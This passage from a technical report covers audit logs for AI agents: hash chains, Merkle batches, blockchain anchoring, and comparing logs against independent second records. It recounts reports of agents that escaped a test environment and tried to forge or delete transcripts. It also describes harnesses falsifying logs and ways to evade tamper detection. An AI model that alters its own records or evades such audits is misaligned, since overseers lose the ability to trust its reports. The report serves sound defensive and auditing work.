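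Its European companion, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), links logging to the Act. It has separate clauses for hazardous situations, substantial modifications and the two kinds of monitoring, and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements.

Neither standard was final when Smith (2026) reviewed them in *Two standards, one architecture* in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, and DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* lists its European version at the same stage. The European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. Its catalogue entry shows that it went out for public comment on 28 May 2026 and lists publication for 30 May 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the formal vote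 if the public enquiry goes well, which could save time if it covers this draft.

A published standard gains legal effect under the Act only after the European Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first AI Act standard to reach this point concerns quality management. Until a logging standard follows, companies have only guidance, such as the logging guide from Spain's AI supervisor described in Valín's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* (2026).

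The two IETF proposals have less standing than their format suggests, because anyone can submit an Internet-Draft and it lapses after six months unless renewed. Sharif posted the first version of one in March 2026 as an individual submission, which no working group had adopted at the time. The second version, of 19 August, expires on 19 February 2027. It still gives August 2026 as the date for the Act's high-risk duties and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the lifecycle of AI systems, so it is not a reliable source on the law. The draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz carried an expiry date of 19 November 2026.

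Developers are more likely to encounter OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for details such as the model requested and the tool called. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as under development, and by default they left out the text of prompts and responses. A team that relied on such defaults could record that its agent had called a tool but not the values needed to apply a policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that OpenTelemetry records help cooperative operators find faults but do not protect against an operator who rewrites them.

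### How long to keep the record

Auditors need to examine a log before its retention period ends. If the treasury voluntarily followed the Act's six-month minimum, it could delete the transfer's log entry on 3 December 2026. A depositor who complained in January would then find the payment on the blockchain but no score. Sharif recommends keeping logs for twelve months for high-risk systems, to allow for audit cycles and investigations. For payments, the time limit for bringing a legal claim seems a better guide than either figure.

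Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy. The treasury entry contains hardly any personal data, but the email agent's log names recipients and may include their documents. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to have their data erased. Exceptions include data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. These exceptions can justify keeping a log entry for a time, but not keeping everything indefinitely.

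One answer is to log hashes instead of content. The Sharif draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the audit record. In its worked example, an agent screens a £500 transfer against sanctions lists, and the entry contains the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. An auditor who already has the arguments can check them against the hash but cannot read them from the entry. Unless the operator keeps the originals elsewhere, hashing necessarily creates the missing-field problem. The draft has an optional readable field for a risk score, but this is the agent's own assessment, not the published score that T-4 requires.

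Hashing does not reliably make data anonymous either, because anyone with a customer list can guess the email address behind a hash. The GDPR covers data that someone can link to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, so such a hash may still be personal data. The draft is inconsistent on this point, since it states that nobody can reverse its hashes but also tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form". Including a secret random value in the hash, as in a commitment, prevents the guessing. Once the operator destroys both that value and the content, nobody can use the remaining hash to identify the person.

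Encrypted content is readable only as long as somebody holds the key. The Flight Recorder encrypts the full content and stores it separately from a short record that contains its hash. Each event has its own key, so an operator can open three of 1,000 events for an auditor without revealing the rest. Destroying an event's key should make its content unreadable in every copy, including backups.

The Flight Recorder's design does not quite let an operator erase a single event by deleting its key. The software computes each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. An operator who deletes one event's key can therefore compute it again, while deleting the master secret makes every event unreadable. Erasing events individually would require an independent random key for each. The hash of the original content also stays in the record, so someone could guess predictable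 content and check the guess against the hash, unless the content includes a random value. Even with both changes, a lawyer could argue that the encrypted data still exist and that someone may have kept a copy of the key. No log format can settle whether this counts as erasure under Article 17.

Sharif handles deletion differently, by replacing the deleted entry with a *tombstone* that keeps its identifier, its time and the hash of the original. Later entries still connect to the tombstone, and everyone can see that something is missing. But the operator writes the reason for the deletion. The operator could delete an entry with a score above 0.30 and label the deletion a privacy request, and the auditor would know only that an entry had existed. Someone outside the operator's control should therefore confirm each request before the operator deletes the content.

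## Making later changes to the record visible

The log entry for the Pool B transfer is stored on a machine that the operator controls. The operator could change a recorded score from 0.35 to 0.27, and the altered entry would look like any other. Bindschaedler and colleagues protect their Flight Recorder against this in layers, each of which detects changes that the layers below it miss. The layers let someone who holds an older hash notice a change, but they don't prevent it.

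### One way to write each entry

A hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry, but JSON, a text format common in software logs, allows the same data to be written in several ways. For example, `{"pool":"B","score":0.3}` and `{"score":0.30,"pool":"B"}` have different hashes. If a program exports the log with the fields in another order, the hashes stop matching even though nobody has altered the data. An operator who did alter an entry could then blame the mismatch on the export.

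*Canonical serialization* prevents this with fixed rules for field order, number format and character encoding. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, treats it as a security issue, because two systems can otherwise hash different bytes for what both record as the same event. The Flight Recorder uses a strict form of CBOR, a compact binary format, and Brömme also points to a canonical scheme for JSON. Agent developers have not settled on either. *Execution receipts for AI agents*, a proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum, asks readers which format to use. An auditor therefore needs the log's exact format rules as well as the log.

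### A chain over three entries

Suppose the harness in the constructed case writes three entries for the payment:

1. the risk service's reply for Pool B (`e1`);
2. the policy check that allowed the payment (`e2`);
3. the transfer of $48,000 (`e3`).

In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If H is the hash function and the entries are `e1`, `e2` and `e3`, their hashes are `h1 = H(e1)`, `h2 = H(e2, h1)` and `h3 = H(e3, h2)`.

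Changing the score in entry 1 changes that entry's hash, which then differs from the one stored in entry 2. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to an entry that no longer exists. Swapping two entries also breaks the links.

Entry 3 is the last in the chain, so someone can edit or remove it without breaking any of the remaining links. An operator can also rewrite the whole chain, because the hash function is public. After changing entry 1, the operator computes a new `h1`, puts it into entry 2, and does the same for each later entry. At the Flight Recorder's speed of about 48 microseconds per entry, rewriting 2,400 entries would take roughly a tenth of a second. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key.

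Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on a logging package for agents, describes how to detect a rewritten or shortened hash chain. A witness outside the operator's control regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. A rewritten chain then no longer matches the stored hash, and a shortened one has fewer entries than the witness recorded.

### Batches and their roots

With only a chain, proving that entry 1 leads to `h3` requires every entry in between. The Flight Recorder therefore also builds a Merkle tree from each batch of entries, usually 100, and seals the batch with the tree's root.

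If a batch contains only the three treasury entries, the software repeats the last hash to make the number even, so the root is `M = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h3))`. To prove that the risk service's reply belongs to the batch, the operator supplies that entry and two hashes, `h2` and `H(h3, h3)`. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with `h2` and then with `H(h3, h3)`, and compares the outcome with `M`. In a batch of 100 entries, this *inclusion proof* consists of seven hashes, and the auditor doesn't have to see the other 99 entries.

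The root also covers the last entry in the batch, which closes the gap at the end of the chain as long as nobody can replace the root. Until the software seals a batch, only the chain protects its entries.

Someone could still remove an entire batch along with its root. The Flight Recorder reveals this by linking each root to the previous one. The value for batch *t* is `R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))`, so a missing batch leaves its successor without a valid predecessor.

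### Anchoring

An operator can recompute entries, batches and linked roots as easily as a simple chain. *Anchoring* prevents this by placing each linked root where the operator cannot alter it. The Flight Recorder sends the root to a smart contract of about 30 lines on a public blockchain. The contract stores the 32-byte root, a reference to the previous root, the sender's address, the batch number and the time of the block. None of the log's content goes onto the blockchain.

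Anchoring also exposes an operator who keeps two histories, an attack called *equivocation* or a fork. The treasury's operator could show depositors a log with a score of 0.27 and show its insurer another with 0.35. Both chains would be valid, but only one would match the anchored root. If the same sender anchors two different roots for one batch, Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the earlier root as the record and the later as evidence of misconduct.

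This rule works only if everyone knows which sender and contract belong to the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish both in a signed statement. Without one, the operator could anchor two histories from two unrelated addresses and, after Pool B fails, acknowledge the more convenient one. The other parties should therefore obtain the statement before the agent starts work. Using a blockchain means they don't have to agree in advance on where the anchor will be published, but they still have to agree on the address it will come from.

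As Brömme explains, an anchor's timestamp proves that the data existed by that time, but not when the event took place. Because of fees and delays, anchors from several agents may also reach the blockchain in a different order from the agents' actions.

### How the Flight Recorder performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python, adding one layer at a time. They generated artificial logs of up to 10,000 tool calls, including file changes, database queries, approvals and delegations. To test detection, they made each kind of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, including the last two.

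| Attack | Plain log or fixed fields only | With hash chain | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected changes at nine of ten positions (90%) and missed only the final entry. The software raised no false alarms. For the last row, the experimenters recorded a second version of the log and compared it with the anchored roots of the original.

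These detection rates apply to an attacker who changes an entry without recomputing the later hashes. An attacker who recomputed them would have evaded detection by the hash chain every time, and by the Merkle batches too if they also replaced the stored roots. The log's 10,000 entries filled exactly 100 batches, so even the final entry was in a sealed batch. Hashing practically guarantees detection under these conditions, so the test, which was run only once, mainly checks that the prototype has no obvious mistakes.

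The speed measurements are more informative because they cover 30 runs, though all on one computer. Writing an entry with all layers took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes. An ordinary JSON log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per entry, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full figures as what it adds. At the end of each batch, the software also builds and signs a blockchain transaction, which takes up to about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it. Those 30 milliseconds are still short compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

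The only real data were 38 events from five runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. On these, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4. The events were commands, file edits and file reads, with no approvals or delegations. Bindschaedler and colleagues used them only to measure overhead and did not tamper with any real agent's log. They acknowledge that they did not compare their system with signed digests or a timestamping service, so the results can't show that a blockchain works better than these simpler anchors.

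### Choosing an anchor

Their comparison of five options is an analysis of whom a verifier has to trust.

| Anchor | Whom the verifier must trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | Internal reviews, preferably with storage that prevents overwriting |
| Signed digest: someone signs the latest hash and hands it over | The holder of the signing key | The other side accepts the signer and keeps each digest |
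| Transparency log: a public, append-only Merkle tree | The log's operator | Both sides have agreed on the log |
| Timestamping authority: a service that signs a hash together with the time | The authority | Both sides have agreed on the authority |
| Public blockchain | The network, which must keep running and not reverse old blocks | The sides have agreed on no intermediary |

Amazon's cloud service, for example, provides signed digests for its CloudTrail logs. A customer can use them to check whether its own staff have changed the logs, but they are poor evidence in a dispute with Amazon because Amazon produces them. Brömme similarly argues that an append-only log does not remove the need to trust the operator if the operator also runs the log.

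A timestamping authority shows that a record existed at a certain time, but it doesn't check whether the sender also submitted a different version. An operator could therefore obtain valid timestamps for two versions and later present either. Transparency logs and blockchains publish each root, so anyone who watches them can see both roots. Developers can also combine methods. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recording system for agents, uses a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log without a blockchain.

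If the treasury's owner hires a company to run the agent, their contract can name a timestamping authority, which is simpler than using a blockchain. A depositor in Pool B has no contract with that company and never agreed to any authority, so a public blockchain is better for a dispute with such an outsider. The auditor already relies on one for the payment, so anchoring the record there adds no new party to trust.

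### What anchoring costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 anchors on a test version of Base, and each used 91,800 gas on average. Base is a *layer-2 chain*, a cheaper blockchain that processes transactions itself and publishes data about them on Ethereum. An agent that performs 2,400 recorded actions a day fills 24 batches of 100 and needs 24 anchors, which use about 2.2 million gas.

The cost depends on the price of gas, which users pay in gwei, or billionths of an ether. Under the paper's assumptions, an ether costs $2,500 and a unit of gas costs 30 gwei on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on a layer-2 chain. At those prices, the 24 anchors cost about $165 a day on Ethereum and about $0.06 a day on the layer-2 chain.

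The figure for Ethereum was far too high by late 2026. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* sampled 40 blocks on the afternoon of 26 November and found a median price of 0.062 gwei, with ether at about $1,692. At those prices, the same anchors would cost about $0.23 a day. At Base's minimum price of 0.005 gwei, they would cost just under $0.02 a day. Base also charges for publishing each transaction on Ethereum, which is typically the larger fee. The paper's projection does not mention it.

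These prices may not last. The November sample comes from a US public holiday, and EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks* (2026) suggests that fees were much higher at the start of the month. The minimum price on Base, a layer-2 chain, rose 25-fold between December 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Configuration Changelog*. Maldonado's *Ethereum se tensa, los blobs suben 400% y los rollups pagan* (2026) reports that the price of the Ethereum data space that layer-2 chains use rose by 400% on 4 October.

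The Glamsterdam upgrade will raise the gas cost of anchoring on Ethereum. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) raises the charge for a new storage slot from 20,000 to 97,920 gas, and The Block reported that developers had agreed to include the change as it stands. The Flight Recorder's contract stores each root under a new batch number, so every anchor needs at least one new slot. The extra 78,000 gas would nearly double the cost of an anchor, and the increase would be larger for a contract that fills several slots. For an agent that moves $48,000 at a time, even a multiple of the November price is negligible. But at the paper's price for Ethereum, anchoring would cost about $60,000 a year, and a layer-2 chain would be the obvious choice.

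### Opening single entries to an auditor

An auditor of the Pool B transfer needs to read some entries, but not to see the rest of the treasury's business. The Flight Recorder puts only a short record of each entry into the chain and the Merkle tree, and stores the encrypted content separately. The record contains the content's hash, along with the tool's name and the time in readable form.

HKDF, a standard key-derivation function, derives each batch key from the master secret and each entry's key from its batch key. The derivation cannot be reversed, so an auditor who receives the key for the transfer's entry cannot use it to compute the batch key or any other entry's key. The auditor decrypts the content, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the record. If the operator supplied altered content, the hashes differ. The auditor then uses the inclusion proof to check the record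 against the anchored root.

An operator could still open only favourable entries. The parties agreed that, for the treasury, the highest score between 13:52 and 14:02 counts. If the auditor receives all the short records, their readable tool names and times show every logged call to the risk tool in those ten minutes, and the auditor can demand the key to each one.

The scheme protects undisclosed entries only while the operator decides what to hand over. If a court orders the operator to disclose a batch key, all 100 entries in that batch become readable. An attacker who captures a machine holding the master secret can read every entry, including old ones. Schneier and Kelsey's design was meant to keep old entries unreadable after such a capture.

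The operator may also lose the content of an entry, or claim to have lost it. The anchor still proves that an entry with a certain hash existed, but nobody can recover the entry itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore call for a separate agreement on storage. For instance, the operator could give the other side encrypted copies in advance, which stay unreadable until the operator releases a key.

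### The hour before the anchor

The treasury agent takes 2,400 actions a day, or 100 an hour if they are evenly spread, so its transfer at 14:02 could remain unanchored for up to an hour. An operator who noticed at 14:10 that the transfer had broken T-4 would still have time to alter the record, but one who wanted to change the score after Pool B failed two days later would be too late.

Smaller batches shorten this period. With ten entries per batch, it falls to six minutes, but the number of anchors rises to 240 a day, which cost about $2.30 on Ethereum at the November price. Brömme suggests anchoring important events immediately and leaving routine ones to regular batches. The harness could anchor the score and the policy check before it sends the money. If the anchor and the payment are on the same blockchain, the order of the blocks proves that the record of the check existed before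 the payment.

An operator can also delay an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone outside has to watch for this. If a batch closes only after 100 entries, the watcher can't easily tell a withheld root from a period with few entries. If the operator commits to an anchor every hour, even for an empty batch, the watcher can see when one is missing.

Anchoring does not protect entries written after an attacker has taken over the *host*, the machine that runs the agent and its recorder. Schneier and Kelsey state the same limit for their own logs. Brömme describes a compromised logging system that suppresses a real message and anchors a harmless substitute. The attacker may be the agent itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brömme, investigators documented attempts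 to forge, edit or delete transcripts and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

Moving the recorder to a machine that the agent cannot access reduces this risk. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) does this with a gateway that checks each tool call and keeps its own hash-chained log. An agent that takes over its own host then has no credentials to change that log. The gateway's operators can still rewrite the entire database, and Kodathala acknowledges that only an external anchor would reveal this.

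Anchoring does less against a dishonest operator, who controls the host from the first entry. The operator can still lie, but has to choose a version before the next anchor and keep to it. For the Pool B transfer, the operator would have to settle on a score within the hour, without knowing that the pool will fail. The operator can also leave the entry out from the start, which leaves no later change for a hash to reveal.

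## Finding what the record leaves out

Neither a hash chain nor an anchor reveals what the harness left out or falsified when it wrote the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, an open-source coding assistant. They added a hash chain to its log and changed the software to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never produced, which stated that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

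This follows from how a hash chain works, so the test only confirms it. A survey by Dai and colleagues is more informative, because it shows that agent developers rarely provide anything better. They examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and OpenAI's Codex, and in all of them only the harness wrote to the record. Three kept an append-only log meant for audits, but an auditor can use it only by trusting the harness. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model judged the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no record written outside the harness. Human annotators checked some of the survey's other verdicts but none of these.

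### Why careful reading is not enough

An auditor might still notice that something in a log does not fit. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks. They made altered copies of 115 logs, each with one message removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of volunteers judged whether each log had been altered.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
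|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five untouched logs, so its flags are weak evidence of tampering. Claude performed best overall and detected about half of the alterations. The experimenters had revised their method until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when given both versions. These rates therefore apply to inconspicuous changes, and cruder ones would presumably be easier to detect.

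Omissions are especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether the aider logs were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones. Claude flagged all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, perhaps because added text gives the reader something to doubt. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, but it also rejected 11 of the 14 honest logs.

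The logs were still useful for identifying the software fault that the agent had worked on. The three models named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs with a log, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. The share of cited passages that they described as corroborated by something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a language model to read logs should therefore not rely on it to determine which parts to trust.

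### Comparing two records in both directions

A *second writer* is a party outside the audited operator's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. Auditors can use that record to tell apart histories that look identical in the agent's log. Zhao notes that financial auditors test completeness in a similar way, by tracing confirmations from third parties into a company's books. Tracing entries the other way, from the agent's log to the second writer's record, tests whether the logged events happened.

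The comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the period, the kinds of action and any permitted differences before reading either record.
2. Split both records into comparable entries, such as one per call with its arguments, result and time.
3. Look for each entry of the outside record in the agent's log. If it has no match, the agent's log omitted it.
4. Look for each entry of the agent's log in the outside record. If it has no match, either the harness invented it or the action bypassed the outside record.
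5. Let each outside entry match only one entry in the agent's log, so that a copy of a genuine entry cannot pass as a second event.

An altered entry can produce two mismatches between the log and outside records, because the original is missing from the log and the altered version appears only there. When a log entry has no match in the outside records, the auditor has to look for the action's effects. For example, if the log reports a payment that the gateway has no record of, the bank statement can show whether any money moved.

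Some differences have to be allowed because a harness adds its own notes, such as "action was not executed", which no outside party would have seen. Dai and colleagues defined these exceptions by an entry's position and type rather than its wording, because a forger could imitate the wording.

Their second writer was a separate program that recorded everything passing between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started and the files it changed. Comparing this record with the aider logs revealed all 28 falsehoods in the logs. In the main test, three harnesses completed 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and the experimenters set every matching rule before the first run. The comparison caught all 19 added messages, 16 of 17 changed ones and 29 of 30 removed ones, for a total of 64 of 66 alterations.

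Neither search raised a false alarm on the 84 unaltered logs. The search for invented entries flagged none of them, and the search for omitted entries flagged 15, all of which really were missing something the harness had left out. The rules were not too lenient to flag invented entries, because that search flagged every log when the experimenters compared these 84, and 115 from an earlier test, with the ledgers of unrelated runs.

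In the earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions written in advance it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to one only after the experimenters read the logs and added more exceptions, so an auditor who meets an unfamiliar format should expect many harmless mismatches at first.

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add entries that would escape detection. The rules caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the log and escaped detection, because the original rules checked only whether the ledger contained the text. A stricter version that limits such reuse, as in step 5, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness, which sometimes stores the same message twice for legitimate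 reasons.

### The refusals that SWE-agent did not record

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call. The log it saves contains neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept.

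With GPT-5.5, this happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the saved logs omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%). The problem was rarer with the other models. Among the study's 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues counted 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

SWE-agent refused these calls, so the missing entries involve no changes to files, but they would have shown what the model tried to do. An auditor who used such a log to check whether an agent attempted a forbidden action before finding a permitted one would get the wrong answer, even though every entry is true. Nothing suggests that SWE-agent's developers intended this, so a gap in a log is not by itself evidence of dishonesty.

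### What each second writer can see

Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. This is reasonable if a company suspects its agent or a supplier's harness. But in a dispute with the operator, a ledger on the operator's own machines is no more independent than the operator's other records. The choice of second writer therefore depends on both whom the auditor suspects and what the writer can observe.

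| Second writer | What it records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Calls that pass through it, including those it refuses | Actions that take another route |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the model's replies | What the harness did with a reply; results it never sent to the model |
| Authorization server | Permissions requested and granted | Whether anyone used a permission; actions that need none |
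| Counterparty, such as the risk service | Requests it received and answers it gave | Requests to anyone else, including a private copy of its software |
| Blockchain | Every transaction from a known address | Events off-chain, and addresses that nobody has disclosed |

A gateway gives good coverage if the agent cannot act without it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that holds an agent's credentials and must sign each call that requires them. The component logs each of these calls when it signs or refuses them. Each signed call also carries the latest hash of the log, so every service the agent contacts receives a checkpoint that the operator cannot take back. A regular signed "heartbeat" reveals if someone switches the component off.

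This design can miss actions that need no credential. A local file edit bypasses the component, but the agent's harness can report the edit, and the component labels that report as the harness's own statement. The treasury agent's requests for scores would also bypass the component if the risk service answered anyone without a login. When the operator runs the gateway, the gateway's record is only as independent as the operator, unless special hardware attests to the code that the gateway runs.

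The model provider is harder for an operator to influence. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. They later added two harnesses that receive the model's replies as a stream, and for these the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. An auditor who wants to use this source has to confirm beforehand that the provider stores the calls and will release them.

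The provider's copy also includes any false information the harness sends to the model. In one test, the experimenters had a harness change failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. The change took effect in 11 runs, and each time the record of model traffic contained the false result. The separate record of processes exposed all 11, because it held the exit codes showing that the tests had failed. A treasury harness could similarly change a score of 0.34 to 0.27 before sending it to the model. The provider's copy would then match the agent's log, and only the risk service's record would show 0.34.

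The main test missed two alterations, one of them for a related reason. The harness never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, so a change to that result leaves no trace in the model traffic. The comparison also does not check the prompts that the harness writes. The study covers only coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, with a single operator. Its results strongly support keeping a second record, but its detection rates may not hold for agents that run for days or handle payments.

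Counterparties already keep logs for their own purposes, but an auditor may have trouble obtaining them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor the company hosting it can forge a receipt without the service's key. In a test with a simulated log, each receipt took about half a millisecond to create and was smaller than half a kilobyte.

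The receipts contain only hashes of the request and the answer, unless the service adds other fields. A receipt could therefore prove that the treasury agent asked for a score at a certain time without showing what the score was. The contents are encrypted, but each receipt shows which service signed it and a reference derived from the agent's access token. A depositor who knew that reference could count the risk service's receipts and ask the owner to open each one.

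The scheme has weaknesses that signatures cannot fix. A service can collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. The transparency log's operator can return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten will pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, publishing receipts in several logs, or requiring the log's operator to sign a statement that the answer is complete. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

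For payments, the blockchain already provides a second record that the auditor can read for free. For the steps before the payment, the counterparty's log is usually the best second record, because the counterparty sees the original request and has the least reason to protect the operator. This doesn't hold if the counterparty is itself to blame, since a risk service that had issued a badly wrong score, for example, would also have a motive to change its log.

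### Proving what a server sent

Sometimes the counterparty keeps no log or will not share its log. The auditor then needs proof that the data in the agent's log came from the stated source.

The simplest proof is a *signed data feed*, in which the source signs each value together with its timestamp. Anyone with the source's public key can check the signature later, even if the value arrived through the operator's harness. Blockchain oracles often combine signed reports from several sources and use the median, so that one false report cannot determine the result. For both methods, someone must set up signing before the data are needed.

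Most web services don't sign their answers. They use HTTPS, which protects the connection with keys that the server and the client share. The client can verify that an answer came from the server, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because it has the same keys and could have forged the answer.

TLSNotary, a protocol for such proofs, solves this by splitting the client's keys for the connection between the client and an independent notary, so that neither can complete the connection alone. The client can read the answer, while the notary sees only encrypted data and signs a commitment to it. The client can later reveal selected parts, such as a risk score, and keep its password hidden. The server does not have to change anything. DECO, a related protocol from 2020, also splits the keys and lets the client prove, for example, that a balance exceeds a certain amount without revealing the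 balance.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies these proofs to whole agents. Its framework, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), starts with a document that lists the agent's model, its tools and the method for verifying each one. Every step of a run has its own proof, and a verifier checks that the steps fit together. With TLSNotary, the first call to a language model took 15% to 80% longer than usual. By the 32nd call in a conversation, calls took roughly two to seven times as long as usual, because each one resends the growing conversation. The researchers also built a trading agent whose authenticated decisions took 5.8 seconds on average, which is acceptable for an agent that trades only occasionally.

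If the notary is honest, these proofs establish where an answer came from, but not that the operator has shown every answer. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that whoever hosts the agent can still choose which results to reveal and can present an old proof as if it were new. Trusted timestamps would help with old proofs. Selective disclosure is harder to prevent, because a valid proof of one result, such as a score of 0.27, contains no information about other requests.

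A signed or notarised input can also be wrong. VET assumes that the server behaves correctly. Suppose someone briefly pushes up the price of a rarely traded token that Pool B holds. A feed that works correctly would sign the inflated price, the risk service would calculate a low score from it, and every proof would be valid. Comparing several independent sources reduces this risk, unless they all take their prices from the same market.

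### The missing score

In the constructed treasury case, the auditor compares the agent's log with the risk service's log for the ten minutes before the transfer at 14:02. Both contain the score of 0.27. The service's log also shows an earlier call for Pool B at 13:58, which used data from 13:55 and returned 0.34. The agent's log has no entry for that call, although all its hashes and anchors are valid.

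The parties had agreed that the highest score returned in those ten minutes would count. The data behind the 0.34 were seven minutes old at the time of the transfer, so the operator cannot dismiss the score as out of date. The agent's own log records that nobody approved the payment. The transfer therefore broke Policy T-4, which contradicts the claim that every transfer on 3 June met the policy. The auditor does not need to know whether the service's log is complete, because another entry could not lower the highest score.

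This verdict does not depend on who made the call at 13:58, because the agreed rule counts every score the service returned for the pool. An auditor can show that the agent's log omitted one of the agent's own calls only if the service's log identifies the caller, for example by an access key that only the agent used.

The auditor also cannot tell from the gap why the entry is missing. Someone may have removed the inconvenient score before the harness wrote it, or the harness may record only the last of several similar calls. The auditor can look for a pattern in the day's other requests. A software fault is likely if the log lacks the earlier call whenever the agent asked twice, but if only calls that returned more than 0.30 are missing, the auditor has much more reason to suspect deliberate removal and ask the operator for an explanation.

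The model provider's stored calls could show whether the model received the 0.34. If the number appears in the text sent to the model, the model had the higher score before it described Pool B as the safer choice. If it does not appear, the harness may have withheld the score from the model as well as from the log.

The operator might reply that the risk service returned 0.34 by mistake. This would not change the verdict, because the agreed rule uses the scores that the service returned. It would matter for deciding who was at fault, but the service's log is not enough to establish whether there was a mistake. The log records the score but does not show whether the published risk model produces it from the 13:55 data.

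## Verifying a reported computation by running it again

The simplest way to check whether the published risk model produced Pool B's scores of 0.34 and 0.27 is to run it again on the same data and compare the results. This works well for a small program but is harder for a large language model, which can return different text for the same prompt.

### What the check has to establish

Let `f` be the program, `w` its weights (the numbers a model learned in training), `x` the full input, `s` the settings and `r` the random seed. Any check of an off-chain computation, whether by rerun or by another method, must establish two things:

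1. `y = f(w, x, s, r)`, where the operator's commitments fix every item on the right;
2. the agent used this `y`, and no other result, in its transaction.

Each item needs its own commitment, because an operator can exploit any that remains open.

| What must be fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Weights and their number format | The provider runs a cheaper model under the name of a better one |
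| Full input | Someone adds a hidden instruction, such as one that favours Pool B |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the model choose unlikely words more often |
| Random seed | The operator redraws until the model names the pool the operator wants |
| Software version | Honest reruns differ, and a dishonest operator can blame any mismatch on the version |
| Output and resulting transaction | The operator computes one answer correctly and acts on another |

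It can be hard to ensure that a rerun uses the same weights, because many providers *quantize* a model, storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its outputs. A signature on the original weights doesn't cover the quantized file that runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes a signed record of the conversion, from which others can rebuild the quantized file bit for bit and compare hashes.

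The input includes more than the user's prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying commercial model services, uses committed templates for hidden system prompts, tool instructions and the setting for reasoning effort. Without these templates, a provider could secretly shorten the model's reasoning to save money.

An operator who controls the seed can generate several outputs and report the one it prefers. A rerun will not detect this, because the model did produce the reported output from that seed. Kroll and colleagues' rule for lotteries applies here too, so no interested party should control the seed.

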